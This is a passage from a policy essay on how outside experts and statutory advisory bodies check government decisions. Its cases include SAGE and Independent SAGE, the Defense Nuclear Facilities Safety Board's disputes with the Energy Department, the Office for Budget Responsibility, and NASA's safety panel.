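Practice varied across the United Kingdom. Wales published nearly all its advisory group's documents from May 2020. Scotland published short summaries from the start, but it published no full minutes until November 2020 and released few of the papers. In Northern Ireland, officials did not even give the advisory group's minutes to the ministers on the Executive Committee.

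### Recommendation 4 and the government's reply

In November 2025 Hallett recommended that governments publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters, and the minutes of expert groups, at the earliest opportunity in a major emergency. Her Recommendation 4 allows exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety or commercial confidentiality.

Publishing economic advice would be the largest change. In September 2020 the chancellor received a briefing paper on SAGE's proposed circuit breaker. It described the economic effects as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but it contained no analysis of the economic damage if infections kept rising. An economist could have spotted this omission without secret data. Boris Johnson seems to have noticed a gap too, because in October he asked in writing for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".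 Officials who expect publication might prepare such a paper more carefully, though they might also put less in writing.

The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. It cited 2024 guidance that SAGE papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate", and said the Government Office for Science would try to publish them as soon as practicable. It promised to clarify who is responsible for publishing technical advice, but did not specifically commit to releasing economic or social advice.

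The reply also left it to "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of publication, taking account of the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion. Some of this is reasonable, because early advice about a new threat may be wrong and a warning of shortages could start panic buying. Public opinion is a worse reason for secrecy, because a government could use it to withhold advice that would make its policy unpopular. None of Hallett's examples would cover that. A fixed timetable would also let outsiders see when a paper was overdue, which they cannot do if it is due "when appropriate".

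### Abuse of advisers

Wainwright thought it was right to publish SAGE's advice, but he said publication led to more abuse of the scientists, as his office had feared. The office had to arrange counselling and security advice for them. He blamed the problem on publishing SAGE's advice and nothing else from within government, which made the scientists look more responsible for policy than they were.

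Some of the abuse was severe. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, said people had threatened to cut his family's throats. Devi Sridhar, who served on the Scottish advisory group and received death threats, said she did not know whether she would join such a group again.

These cases are weak evidence against publishing minutes. Whitty and Van-Tam were famous from televised press conferences, and Sridhar was often in the media. Hallett thought ministers may have contributed to the abuse by repeatedly saying they were "following the science". If so, publishing the economic advice as well might have drawn some attention away from the scientists, though economists might then have received threats too.

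When Wainwright gave evidence, Hallett asked him whether the government could publish the advisers' specialities without their names. He said that might work, but that the participants had all agreed to be named. "They didn't know what was going to come," she replied. But if the advisers were anonymous, outsiders could not check their financial interests or notice when a few institutions dominated a group.

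Hallett's Recommendation 5 would keep the advice public and do more to protect the people who write it. It calls for standard terms of appointment that include support services, security advice and payment for advisers who must spend time away from their jobs. The government said SAGE participants already receive support and security advice, and promised to update their terms by 2027. Even the Government Office for Science, which had dealt with the abuse, defended full publication in its closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

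### Independent SAGE

In May 2020 David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE with The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation. According to *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society*, King complained that outsiders were told nothing about how SAGE reached its decisions and that the media could not challenge the chief advisers.

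The group had 12 to 14 members and a separate team of behavioural scientists. They met online every Thursday, according to McKee, Altmann and colleagues (2022) in *Open science communication*. After the government ended its daily press conferences in June 2020, the group began holding public briefings on Fridays, timed to follow the weekly release of official data. It also wrote reports with mayors, trade unions and teachers, who knew things about schools and workplaces that were not in the national figures. A few members also advised official SAGE groups, so the two bodies were not completely separate.

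On 21 August 2020 Independent SAGE advised universities to teach online by default that autumn. It did not need confidential data to recognise the danger of moving over a million students around the country and into shared housing. The Institute for Government later found that the government had not asked SAGE about students' return until it was almost too late. SAGE put online teaching on its shortlist of measures a month after Independent SAGE's advice, as term was beginning. Ministers did not adopt the proposal, and many universities soon had outbreaks.

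There is little evidence that Independent SAGE changed any particular government decision. Its formation may have sped up the publication of SAGE's minutes, but Vallance had already begun that process and MPs were pressing for it too.

Independent SAGE's main advantage over official advisers was that it could speak immediately. In January 2020 Yvonne Doyle, medical director of Public Health England, said in a radio interview that there might already be Covid cases in Britain. Officials then told her to stop giving interviews and said the health secretary would have to approve all media appearances. John Edmunds called the restaurant discount of summer 2020 "a spectacularly stupid idea", but only long after it had ended. *The Covid Inquiry Demonstrates How Scientific Independence Matters*, by Yates, who was a member of Independent SAGE, uses both examples to argue that advisers should be free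 to criticise policy while it is being made.

The *Daily Mail* called the group a "left wing cabal" the day after it formed. *Normal Island* noted that the opposition's health spokesman sometimes appeared at its briefings, which weakened its claim to be free of politics. *The Post-Normal Challenges of COVID-19* argued that the group had further undermined the legitimacy of the official advice. McKee and colleagues openly described the group as issue advocates, in Pielke's sense, who wanted to suppress the virus with as few restrictions as possible and to protect disadvantaged people. Advocates can still find factual errors, but viewers would have had trouble telling whether the group was correcting the government's facts or disputing its aims.

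Independent SAGE was also wrong about SAGE, the body it was named after. SAGE set some of its own questions, as Wainwright told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and so did SPI-M-O. But McKee and colleagues wrote that SAGE and its sub-groups could only answer questions the government put to them, even though SAGE had by then been publishing its papers for a year and a half.

### The air pollution panel

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. A committee of seven advises it, and a larger panel of specialists used to help with each pollutant. In October 2018 the agency disbanded the panel on fine particles, which come from engines, fires and other sources and can lodge deep in the lungs. A year later, 20 of the former members met near Washington and did the review anyway. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer, chaired the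 meeting, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, hosted it.

The panel's members could see almost everything the official committee could, because the EPA publishes drafts of its scientific assessment and of a policy assessment, in which its staff compare the existing limits with possible alternatives. The panel concluded that the existing limits did not protect public health, and advised cutting the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30.

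Most members of the official committee advised keeping the annual limit. Its chair, the risk analyst Tony Cox, doubted the studies showed that cleaner air would prevent deaths. Opponents of tighter limits had complained for years that the health records behind the most influential studies were confidential. The reconvened panel could not inspect those records. But in 2000 a research institute funded jointly by the EPA and the motor industry had given an independent team access to the data from two of the main studies, and the team largely confirmed the results.

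The EPA kept both limits in December 2020. After the change of government it reconsidered them, Frey took a senior post at the agency, and several of his colleagues joined its new advisory panels. In February 2024 the EPA cut the annual limit to 9, within the range Frey's panel had recommended, but kept the daily limit unchanged. The panel had a detailed scientific case ready for officials who wanted it, but the election probably contributed more to the change. In November 2025, under another administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down the tighter limit.

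The panel's host opposed much of the first Trump administration's environmental policy, so critics could easily call the exercise partisan. The EPA was also legally free to treat the panel's letter like any other public comment, whereas it must explain important departures from its official committee's recommendations.

### The Vaccine Integrity Project

In April 2025 an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota set up the Vaccine Integrity Project, with money from a foundation created by the Walmart heiress Christy Walton. Its founders feared that federal vaccine advice would become unreliable, and they became more worried in June, when the health secretary dismissed the government's entire vaccine committee.

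The project reviews published research. In December 2025 it examined the American practice of vaccinating all babies against hepatitis B soon after birth, drawing on more than 400 studies, and found no benefit in delaying the first dose. Three days later the government's new committee voted to stop recommending the birth dose for every baby whose mother had tested negative for the virus, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopted the change that month.

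The project had more influence outside the federal government. Medical societies drew on its earlier review of vaccines against Covid-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) when they made their own recommendations. But the project could not replace the official committee, whose votes help determine which vaccines insurers have to cover and which the government buys for poorer children.

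The project also lacked access to some of the safety data. The CDC monitors vaccines through the electronic records of several large health care organisations, and a rare side effect could show up there well before anyone published a study. The project's finding of no new safety problems was based only on published evidence.

Some public health specialists worried that competing recommendations would confuse patients. The project also said its purpose was to safeguard vaccine use, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether it would have publicised an unwelcome result. Other scientists could at least repeat its reviews, because it relied on published studies.

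### Which errors outsiders can find

Outsiders do best when the mistake is in something the government has shown them. At the press conference on 31 October 2020 that announced England's second lockdown, the advisers displayed a graph with one scenario reaching 4,000 deaths a day. Carl Heneghan, a critic of lockdowns, and others soon noticed that this scenario was out of date: it implied about 1,000 deaths a day by 1 November, when the real figure was between 200 and 300. MPs questioned Vallance and Whitty about it on 3 November, two days before the lockdown began, while the decision could still be changed. The lockdown went ahead, with some justification, because the forecasts for hospitals did not depend on that scenario.

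Outside experts find it much harder to detect an error made before publication. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 positive tests out of its daily totals because an old spreadsheet format had run out of rows. Anyone who analysed the totals that week, as Independent SAGE did every Friday, was using figures that were too low by an average of nearly 2,000 cases a day. A careful outsider might have become suspicious after comparing the totals with hospital admissions or a random survey, but finding the missing cases required the laboratories' files, which only officials had.

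Outside experts may also not know which options officials have rejected, or why. Independent SAGE worked with city mayors on proposals for tracing infected people and supporting them while they isolated. It could show that the existing system performed badly, but it could not know whether officials had already rejected a similar plan because they lacked the staff. If they had done so because of a mistaken estimate, outsiders could not have corrected the estimate. The air pollution panel had less of this problem because the EPA had published its staff's comparison of alternative limits more than a year before its decision.

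## Does a legal right to information make the difference?

Outside experts can ask for a government's unpublished figures, but officials are usually free to refuse. A few bodies have a legal right of access to information. They include the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board in the United States, and the Office for Budget Responsibility in Britain. None of these three can decide policy, and officials have withheld important information from all of them.

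### The nuclear safety board

The US Department of Energy (DOE) makes and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, mostly through contractors, and also regulates safety at the sites where they work. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to give the energy secretary independent advice on protecting workers and the public. The board is meant to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety with no significant financial tie to the department or its contractors. It also has about 120 staff, so it is much better equipped than a panel such as SAGE. But it cannot penalise the department or stop it from building a plant.

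DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) requires the secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the department's sites, staff and records as the board "considers necessary" for its work. The second phrase is more valuable because it lets the board judge what it needs. The secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

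The board can station inspectors at the sites and demand reports that the secretary is legally bound to provide. It can also issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce. It may see drafts still under discussion, but must keep them confidential if the law protects them. Twice a year the board and the secretary must each tell Congress which of the board's written requests the secretary has refused, and the secretary must give reasons.

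### The secretary's duty to respond

The nuclear board can make a formal recommendation when it finds a safety problem. It first sends the secretary a draft, and he has 30 days to comment. After the board publishes the final version, he has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and he must publish his answer. If he rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm or revise its advice. He then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish with his reasons and send to committees of Congress. When ministers rejected SAGE's circuit breaker in September 2020, SAGE had no comparable right to a written answer by a fixed date or to a reply before the decision was final.

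The procedure is slow. A secretary who accepts a recommendation has another 90 days to produce a plan and then about a year to carry it out. Five and a half months can pass between the draft recommendation and the plan, even without extensions. That may be quick enough to improve a building's fire protection, but it would be far too slow in an epidemic. In a faster procedure for imminent or severe threats, the board also sends its recommendation to the president, who decides.

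The secretary also has to respond to the board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. In 2019 the board made a recommendation about protecting workers near the tritium plants at Savannah River in South Carolina, who could receive large radiation doses after an earthquake and fire. The department rejected it. The board then used its power to demand an annual report on safety improvements there, and the department missed the deadline for the April 2026 report.

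Accepting a recommendation does not guarantee action either. In 2020 the board said the department's nuclear safety rules were too weak and ambiguous, and the department drew up a plan to fix them. The most important item was a new safety order, due in December 2024. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that the department had not issued the order and had said it could not estimate when it would.

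### The order of 2018

Until May 2018, department staff dealt with the board under a manual that the two agencies had first developed together in 1996. The department then replaced it with Order 140.1, which it wrote largely on its own. *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the department's defence. The deputy secretary said the old manual had blurred the difference between the department, which owns and regulates the sites, and the board, which advises on them.

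The order excluded facilities in the department's lower hazard categories. The board's staff estimated that the order could limit its oversight to 29 per cent of the department's defence nuclear facilities (DNFSB, 2018). The board's technical director also warned that the order could deny it access to the safety analyses describing each facility's hazards, Defense Daily reported. These were estimates of what the order allowed, and the secretary maintained that it did not hinder the board's work. But in April 2019 Joyce Connery, a board member, said officials at one site had twice kept the board's staff out of meetings (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

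The board's members, who came from both parties, objected unanimously. Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018) recorded that they held public hearings and wrote to the congressional committees in charge of defence and spending. In December 2019, 19 months after the order, Congress amended the statute to replace "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" and to extend that access to every defence nuclear facility, whatever its hazard category (notes in the U.S. Code, 2023). The department issued a revised order in June 2020.

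GAO concluded that the 2018 order contained restrictions that had no basis in the law even before Congress amended it. The amendment therefore partly restated a right that the board already had. GAO also reported that the board feared the department could still misuse the exception for people who do not "need" information. It recommended that the two agencies sign a written agreement, which they did in 2022. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress that it had no refusals to report from the previous six months.

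### The refusals of 2026

The same difficulty arose again within months over an underground laboratory in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which test nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons programme, was considering whether to exempt the laboratory from rules on fire suppression and workers' safety. Its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss the matter with officials, and during that time NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption. The board had apparently found a serious problem before the decision was made, but it could not complete its review in time without officials' cooperation.

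On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent site managers new instructions on dealing with the board. Managers were not to hand over draft standards or information about the department's internal deliberations. If they thought a request might exceed the board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The officials stressed that the board only advises, that some buildings at weapons sites are outside its remit, and that its functions do not cover the safety of the weapons themselves.

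DNFSB (2026) disputed the memo in a letter to the energy secretary on 29 April. The officials were right about the limits on the board's functions, but they left out the statute's next sentence, which entitles the board to any information on weapons that it needs for its other work. Their position on drafts is weaker still, because Congress forbade the board to publish deliberative information it receives under the statute, and that ban would be pointless if the board could not receive any.

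It is harder to settle who decides where the board's authority ends. The words "as the Board considers necessary" support letting the board decide, but a board that was the sole judge of its own remit could ask for almost anything. The department let its own managers and lawyers decide, which gave the final word to the people the board is supposed to examine.

DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and had left others unanswered for so long that the board counted them as refusals. The board had lost some of each kind of access:

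- **Data.** The Nevada office stopped sending its fortnightly safety reports, then resumed with parts blacked out. It also cut off the board's staff from its databases.
- **Options.** The department did not supply draft changes to its rules protecting workers from radiation.
- **Reasons.** NNSA refused to release its experts' reviews of two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. It said the reviews were for internal use.

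The board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex. A stray current during this work could be very dangerous. The board's staff had asked for 33 documents and met officials in January and February. On 11 March, the day after the memo's date, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. The board's experts have not been able to find out whether the testers are safe, though nothing in its account shows that they are unsafe.

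DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) records that the board's staff and its inspector general's staff raised the refusals with the Nevada office's chief lawyer. The secretary did not answer the letter of 29 April by the board's deadline, although the law required him to. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (2026) reported in November that the dispute was continuing.

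### A board with one member

By January 2026 the board had only one member left, Patricia Lee. It had lost its quorum of three for the second time in its history, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. Some department officials argued that they did not have to answer a board without a quorum. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and the statute supports her.

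But the vacancies also weakened the board's ability to make recommendations. Without a quorum, the chair can make them for up to a year, and only if another member agrees. Under the statute's 2023 wording, a board with a single member therefore cannot make any recommendation for the secretary to accept or reject in public.

A subpoena would also be difficult. The chair or a member designated by the chair must sign it, and Lee signs her letters simply as a member. She told the secretary that some of the chair's powers remain in force by delegation, but the department might well challenge her authority to sign one. A judge would then have to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch, which American courts are generally reluctant to do.

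The public has lost access too. After the July report, the board stopped posting its inspectors' regular reports while it and the department discussed which documents were sensitive, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The same article reported that President Trump had announced no nominations to the board in his second term, although the White House had asked Congress to increase the board's budget slightly.

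### Did the law protect the board's access?

The board's legal right to information was stronger in 2026 than in 2018, yet it called the new restrictions the most significant in its history. It reported no refusals in the first half of 2025 and eight in the first half of 2026, and because the statute was the same in both periods, its wording cannot explain the increase.

The vacancies do not fully explain it either, because the board already lacked a quorum in July 2025, when it had no refusals to report. The trouble also began before the March memo. Unanswered requests had been building up since October 2025, and NNSA had withdrawn the Nevada reports in January. Most likely, the department's leaders became less willing to cooperate while they were raising production and rewriting safety rules. A full board with a bipartisan majority might have more easily persuaded Congress to intervene,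 as Congress did in 2019.

The right still had some effect. GAO could compare the 2018 order with a legal text, and Congress could amend that text when the department departed from it. The law also requires reports on refusals, so anyone can see which documents the department withheld in 2026 and when. Britain's pandemic modellers never had such a list. By the earlier reasoning about silence, the list gives Congress some grounds for suspicion, though officials might withhold a document that contains nothing embarrassing just to protect their authority.

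Most of this evidence comes from the board, which has an interest in describing its access as essential. The department can point out that its own safety staff still inspect the sites. The sequence shows that losing access stopped some of the board's reviews, but not how many accidents those reviews would have prevented. To estimate that, someone would need to know how often the board found dangers that the department's staff had missed.

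### The Environmental Protection Agency's science board

Congress gave the EPA's Science Advisory Board a narrower right in 1978. When the agency sends a proposed rule to another federal agency for formal review, it must also make the proposal available to the board, along with the "relevant scientific and technical information" on which the proposal is based. The board may then comment on whether the science is adequate.

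The timing is good, because other agencies usually review a proposal before it is published, while it is easy to change. But the right covers only information the EPA already has, and only the option it has chosen, not the alternatives it rejected. The 1978 law also doesn't require the EPA to answer the board's comments.

On 30 April 2018 the EPA published a proposal to limit its use of studies whose underlying data were not public. This could have excluded much of the research on air pollution and health, which relies on confidential medical records. Members of the board said the agency had not consulted them first, so they had received neither the draft nor the evidence for it. In June they asked to review the proposal. The following year Andrew Wheeler, the agency's administrator, consulted them only on the narrower question of how researchers might get secure access to confidential data.

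The board reviewed the whole proposal anyway. It complained in its April 2020 report that the EPA had not fully identified the problem the rule was meant to solve, and had omitted important considerations or presented them without analysis. If the agency had never done that analysis, the board could not have obtained it through its right to information. Such a right also could not have supplied the infection figures that Britain lacked in early 2020.

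The board also reviewed another rule, which reduced the number of streams and wetlands under federal protection. It posted a critical draft at the end of December 2019 but sent its final comments on 27 February 2020, about a month after the agency had signed the rule.

The right is also hard to enforce, because challengers may have to show that a review that never took place would have changed the result. Companies and states that challenged the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health argued that the agency should have submitted it to the board. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding. It said that even if the EPA had broken the law, the challengers had not shown a substantial likelihood that the board's review would have changed the result significantly.

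The law requires the EPA to have a science board of at least nine members, but the agency dismissed the entire board in 2021 and again in January 2025, when it said it would appoint a new one.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes independent forecasts of the economy and the public finances at least twice a year. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, it has a right of access to "all Government information which it may reasonably require" for this work, and it can require officials to explain that information. The word "reasonably" is open to dispute, but the right extends well beyond published figures.

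The OBR learns the chancellor's main tax and spending plans in confidence before a Budget because its forecast has to include their effects. SAGE would have benefited from the same arrangement before the restaurant discount of 2020. But Parliament forbade the OBR to consider the effects of alternative policies, so although it can tell a chancellor that his plan will miss his target, it cannot suggest better plans.

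In September 2022 the OBR had the information it needed for a forecast, but the government did not want one. Kwasi Kwarteng became chancellor on 6 September, and the OBR sent him a draft forecast that day. It offered to update the draft with his policies in time for his first major statement, but he did not ask it to. On 23 September he announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without a published forecast.

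The pound fell to a record low against the dollar three days later. Government bond prices also fell sharply, and on 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds in response. Kwarteng lost his job in October, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts.

The missing forecast was only one cause of the crisis. Investors were also reacting to the size of the tax cuts, and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly made the fall worse. But the government's silence about its finances probably hurt it with investors. Unlike a scientific panel, investors can penalise a government for withholding information by charging it more interest.

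Parliament closed part of the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before the government announces measures that would cost at least 1 per cent of national income in a year, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a report. If it does not, the OBR must tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee and prepare the report anyway. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. A chancellor could still go ahead with a plan that the OBR expected to fail, but could no longer prevent a report by declining to request a forecast.

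The OBR has also missed information because it did not know the information existed. In October 2024 it found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' budgets while it was preparing its March 2024 forecast. The OBR said it would have made a materially different judgement about public spending if it had known. It had a legal right to the figures, but that right was of little use when it did not know what to ask for, so it depended on officials to volunteer them.

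### How the three rights compare

| | Nuclear safety board | EPA Science Advisory Board | Office for Budget Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it see? | Any facility, person or information at the department that it considers necessary, including drafts | Proposed rules and the scientific information behind them, once the EPA sends them to another agency for formal review | Any government information it may reasonably require for its forecasts and other reports |
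| Who settles a refusal? | The secretary can refuse on two grounds and must report this to Congress; a court can enforce a subpoena | The 1978 law names nobody; a court may consider the matter if someone challenges the final rule | The 2011 Act names no special referee; the OBR can complain to Parliament or go to court |
| Must the government reply? | Yes, it must publicly accept or reject formal recommendations | Not under the 1978 law | Under the Treasury's charter, it explains to Parliament if it disagrees with a forecast |
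| Who appoints and removes members? | The president appoints them with the Senate's consent; the statute has no clause on removal | The EPA's administrator does both | The chancellor appoints and removes the three senior members with the Treasury Committee's consent |

The OBR's members have the best protection, because a chancellor needs the agreement of a committee of MPs to dismiss them. The nuclear board has the strongest right to information, but a president can leave its seats empty. If he nominates nobody within 180 days of the end of a member's term, the statute requires him only to send a Senate committee a report with his reasons and a plan for making a nomination, and another report every 90 days until he nominates someone.

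## When does access still fail to give advisers a check?

Scientific advisers can see everything they need and still fail to check a policy. If they promised secrecy in return for access, they may be unable to tell anyone else about a mistake. The agency they advise may hear a warning and not act on it. A minister who dislikes their advice may be able to replace them. Cases from the White House, NASA and the US health department illustrate these problems.

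### The president's scientists and the supersonic airliner

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had far more access to government than most advisory panels do. President Eisenhower moved it into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and its members could study both secret weapons programmes and civilian ones. Several hundred scientists served on its specialist panels. The physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) wrote in *Advice and Dissent* that its independent advice could act as a check on the sometimes self-serving proposals that agencies sent to the president.

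In 1963 the government decided to help pay for an American supersonic airliner to compete with Concorde. Primack and von Hippel traced the idea to the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force, and quoted an early finding that the programme had no economic justification. President Nixon inherited the programme, and in early 1969 his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, asked Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a member of PSAC, to lead a review. In March Garwin's panel recommended that the government withdraw its support, but in September Nixon announced that he would go ahead, and the White House kept the report secret.

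Henry Reuss, a congressman who opposed the aircraft, tried to find out what the panel had advised. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote to him that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical", and that the White House would not release it. Primack and von Hippel concluded that DuBridge had meant to deceive Reuss. Their conclusion is hard to dispute, since the panel had advised the government to abandon the programme.

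Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner that spring, using information that was already public and without disclosing his panel's report. His best-known point was that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at take-off as 50 jumbo jets together. Fifty times the sound power is about 17 decibels more, so anyone with the published noise figures could check this claim. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, after a long campaign in which environmentalists and economists also took part. The White House released the panel's report that August, after campaigners had sued for it.

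In January 1973 Nixon disbanded PSAC. His official reason was to reduce the White House staff, and he passed some of the science adviser's duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. But he was also angry about Garwin's testimony and at scientists who had opposed his missile defence system and the Vietnam War. No statute protected the committee, so he did not need to give Congress a reason. Gerald Ford signed a law in 1976 that re-established a White House science office, but no president appointed a comparable committee until 1990.

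### Secrecy as the price of access

While PSAC still existed, Von Hippel and Primack (1972) complained that the executive exploited its advisers for political advantage and concealed much of their advice. A president who has consulted eminent scientists can give the impression that they support him, and they cannot contradict him without breaking a confidence. Confidential advice can therefore leave the public worse informed than if the president had consulted nobody.

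Reuss could reasonably have guessed that a report the White House would not publish was unfavourable. But he had no way to check what the report said, so DuBridge, unlike Grossman's seller of apples, could misdescribe what he was hiding.

Many advisers nevertheless accepted confidentiality. A former presidential science adviser told The Harvard Crimson in 1972 (*Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy*) that he could not oppose the president because he had served as his assistant, not as a representative of scientists. He thought part-time advisers were much less bound by this, but said their colleagues still considered it bad taste for them to join a public debate. Garwin's testimony had drawn criticism for this reason.

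A president may also stop asking hard questions if he expects the answers to appear in a newspaper, and scientists may be less willing to call a favourite programme hopeless or admit doubts about their own work. Some of PSAC's subjects, such as spy satellites, had to stay secret whatever the advisers wanted. Mervis, in *Mr. President, What About...?*, wrote that advice has to be confidential to be useful to a president, but advisers get their authority from the public's acceptance of their expertise.

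Nixon's response gives this argument some support. Suppose a panel corrects two serious errors a year in private. If it speaks out to correct one more, and the president then abolishes it for three years, it loses six corrections to gain one. But the panel may be able to correct fewer errors in private if the president doesn't fear that it will speak out. Primack and von Hippel argued that advisers who keep quiet to preserve their influence may lose it anyway, because Congress and the public become too poorly informed to hold the government to account. A president who has nothing to fear from Congress can then ignore his advisers with little risk.

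Publication did not prevent PSAC from influencing policy on other subjects. In 1963 President Kennedy released its report on the dangers of pesticides, which largely supported the biologist Rachel Carson's warnings in *Silent Spring*. Primack and von Hippel cited the report as an example of the advisory system at its best. But Kennedy wanted to publish it, so the case is little evidence of how a president would treat advisers who published against his wishes.

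There are several compromises between secrecy and immediate publication:

- **Publication when the decision is announced.** Nixon could have considered Garwin's report privately for six months. Congress would then have had it in September 1969, before voting on money for the prototypes that autumn. A fixed delay of two years would have released it in late March 1971, within days of the final vote.
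- **A confidential report to a legislature.** Members of a congressional committee could have read the report and seen that DuBridge's description was false. This suits military secrets. But the members could not have quoted it in debate or asked outside scientists about it, and a committee that favoured the airliner might have done nothing.
- **A right of correction.** The advisers keep the details secret but may say publicly that the government has misdescribed their conclusions. Garwin could have answered DuBridge's letter in one sentence. This would not help if the government never mentioned the advice at all.

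For a civilian project such as the airliner, publishing the advice at the time of the decision is probably the best of these. It gives the president time to think in private and lets Congress use the advice before spending the money. The panel could have removed any commercial secrets first.

A published report can also mislead. The National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that supplies many government panels, was embarrassed by its report on whether sonic booms from the supersonic airliner would damage buildings. In 1970 it set up a committee to review reports before publication. Primack and von Hippel credited this review with stopping some obviously biased reports.

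Congress opened up much of the system in 1972 with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view. Primack and von Hippel pointed out that the Act appeared not to cover the Academy's 800 or so committees, which made up nearly half of the executive branch's scientific advisory system.

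### NASA's safety panel

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could make its general concerns public. Congress created it after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1 in January 1967. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the space shuttle's loss in 2003, described the panel as a senior advisory committee meant to review safety studies and operating plans. Its members could visit launch sites and contractors and question engineers, and they reported every year.

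In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just finished a term as the panel's chair, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. NASA was postponing improvements to ageing equipment, and he feared that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too small. He said his concern was not about the next flight or two. On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

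Blomberg's warning was right in general but did not identify the foam, so NASA could agree that its margins were shrinking and still have no particular reason to stop a launch. Foam had fallen off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. A panel that meets a few times a year would have had to pick this problem out of thousands that NASA had already accepted.

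During *Columbia*'s flight, NASA engineers suspected wing damage and asked for pictures from military satellites or telescopes. Mission managers turned them down. The engineers knew much more about the danger than the advisory panel did, but they had no power to make the managers investigate. More access for the panel would not have helped, because nobody consulted it during a flight.

NASA also had some control over who sat on the panel. Around the time of Blomberg's warning, it replaced five of the nine members and two consultants. NASA said it wanted younger people with more up-to-date skills, but some of those who left suspected it wanted less criticism.

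After the accident, the investigation board and Congress criticised the panel's lack of influence, according to FlightGlobal. In September 2003 all nine members and their two consultants resigned. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would give NASA and Congress freedom to "revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission", SpaceNews reported. Two months later, NASA (2003) announced nine new members and a new charter. Congress later required the panel to send its annual report to Congress as well as to NASA.

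To prevent another accident, the investigation board recommended creating a technical authority inside NASA rather than relying on a better advisory panel. The authority would be independent of the shuttle programme's budget and schedule, and would control the safety requirements and approve any exemptions from them. It could therefore stop a launch without having to persuade someone else, as an adviser must. The drawback is that the authority shares responsibility for the decision and may come under the same pressure to fly as everyone else.

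A second advisory group then assessed whether NASA had carried out the 15 recommendations the board wanted completed before the next flight. In 2005 it found that NASA had not fully met three of them, including the one on preventing loose debris. NASA judged the remaining risk acceptable and launched *Discovery* that July. A large piece of foam again came off the tank, but this time it missed the shuttle. NASA then grounded the fleet for almost a year. The group had full access and a precise question, and it answered in time, but it had no power to delay the launch.

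### The removal of the American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has had much more influence than NASA's panel. Since 1964 it has advised the government on who should receive which vaccines, and the director of the CDC has usually followed its advice. That advice also determines which vaccines most private insurers must cover for free. The CDC's scientists have long helped the committee and shared their unpublished data with it.

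Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In May he ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, without consulting the committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he named the first of their replacements.

Kennedy said he was restoring public trust in vaccines. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although its members had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). The lawyer Aaron Siri, who supported the removals, argued in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the former members had cared about promoting vaccines and very little about their safety.

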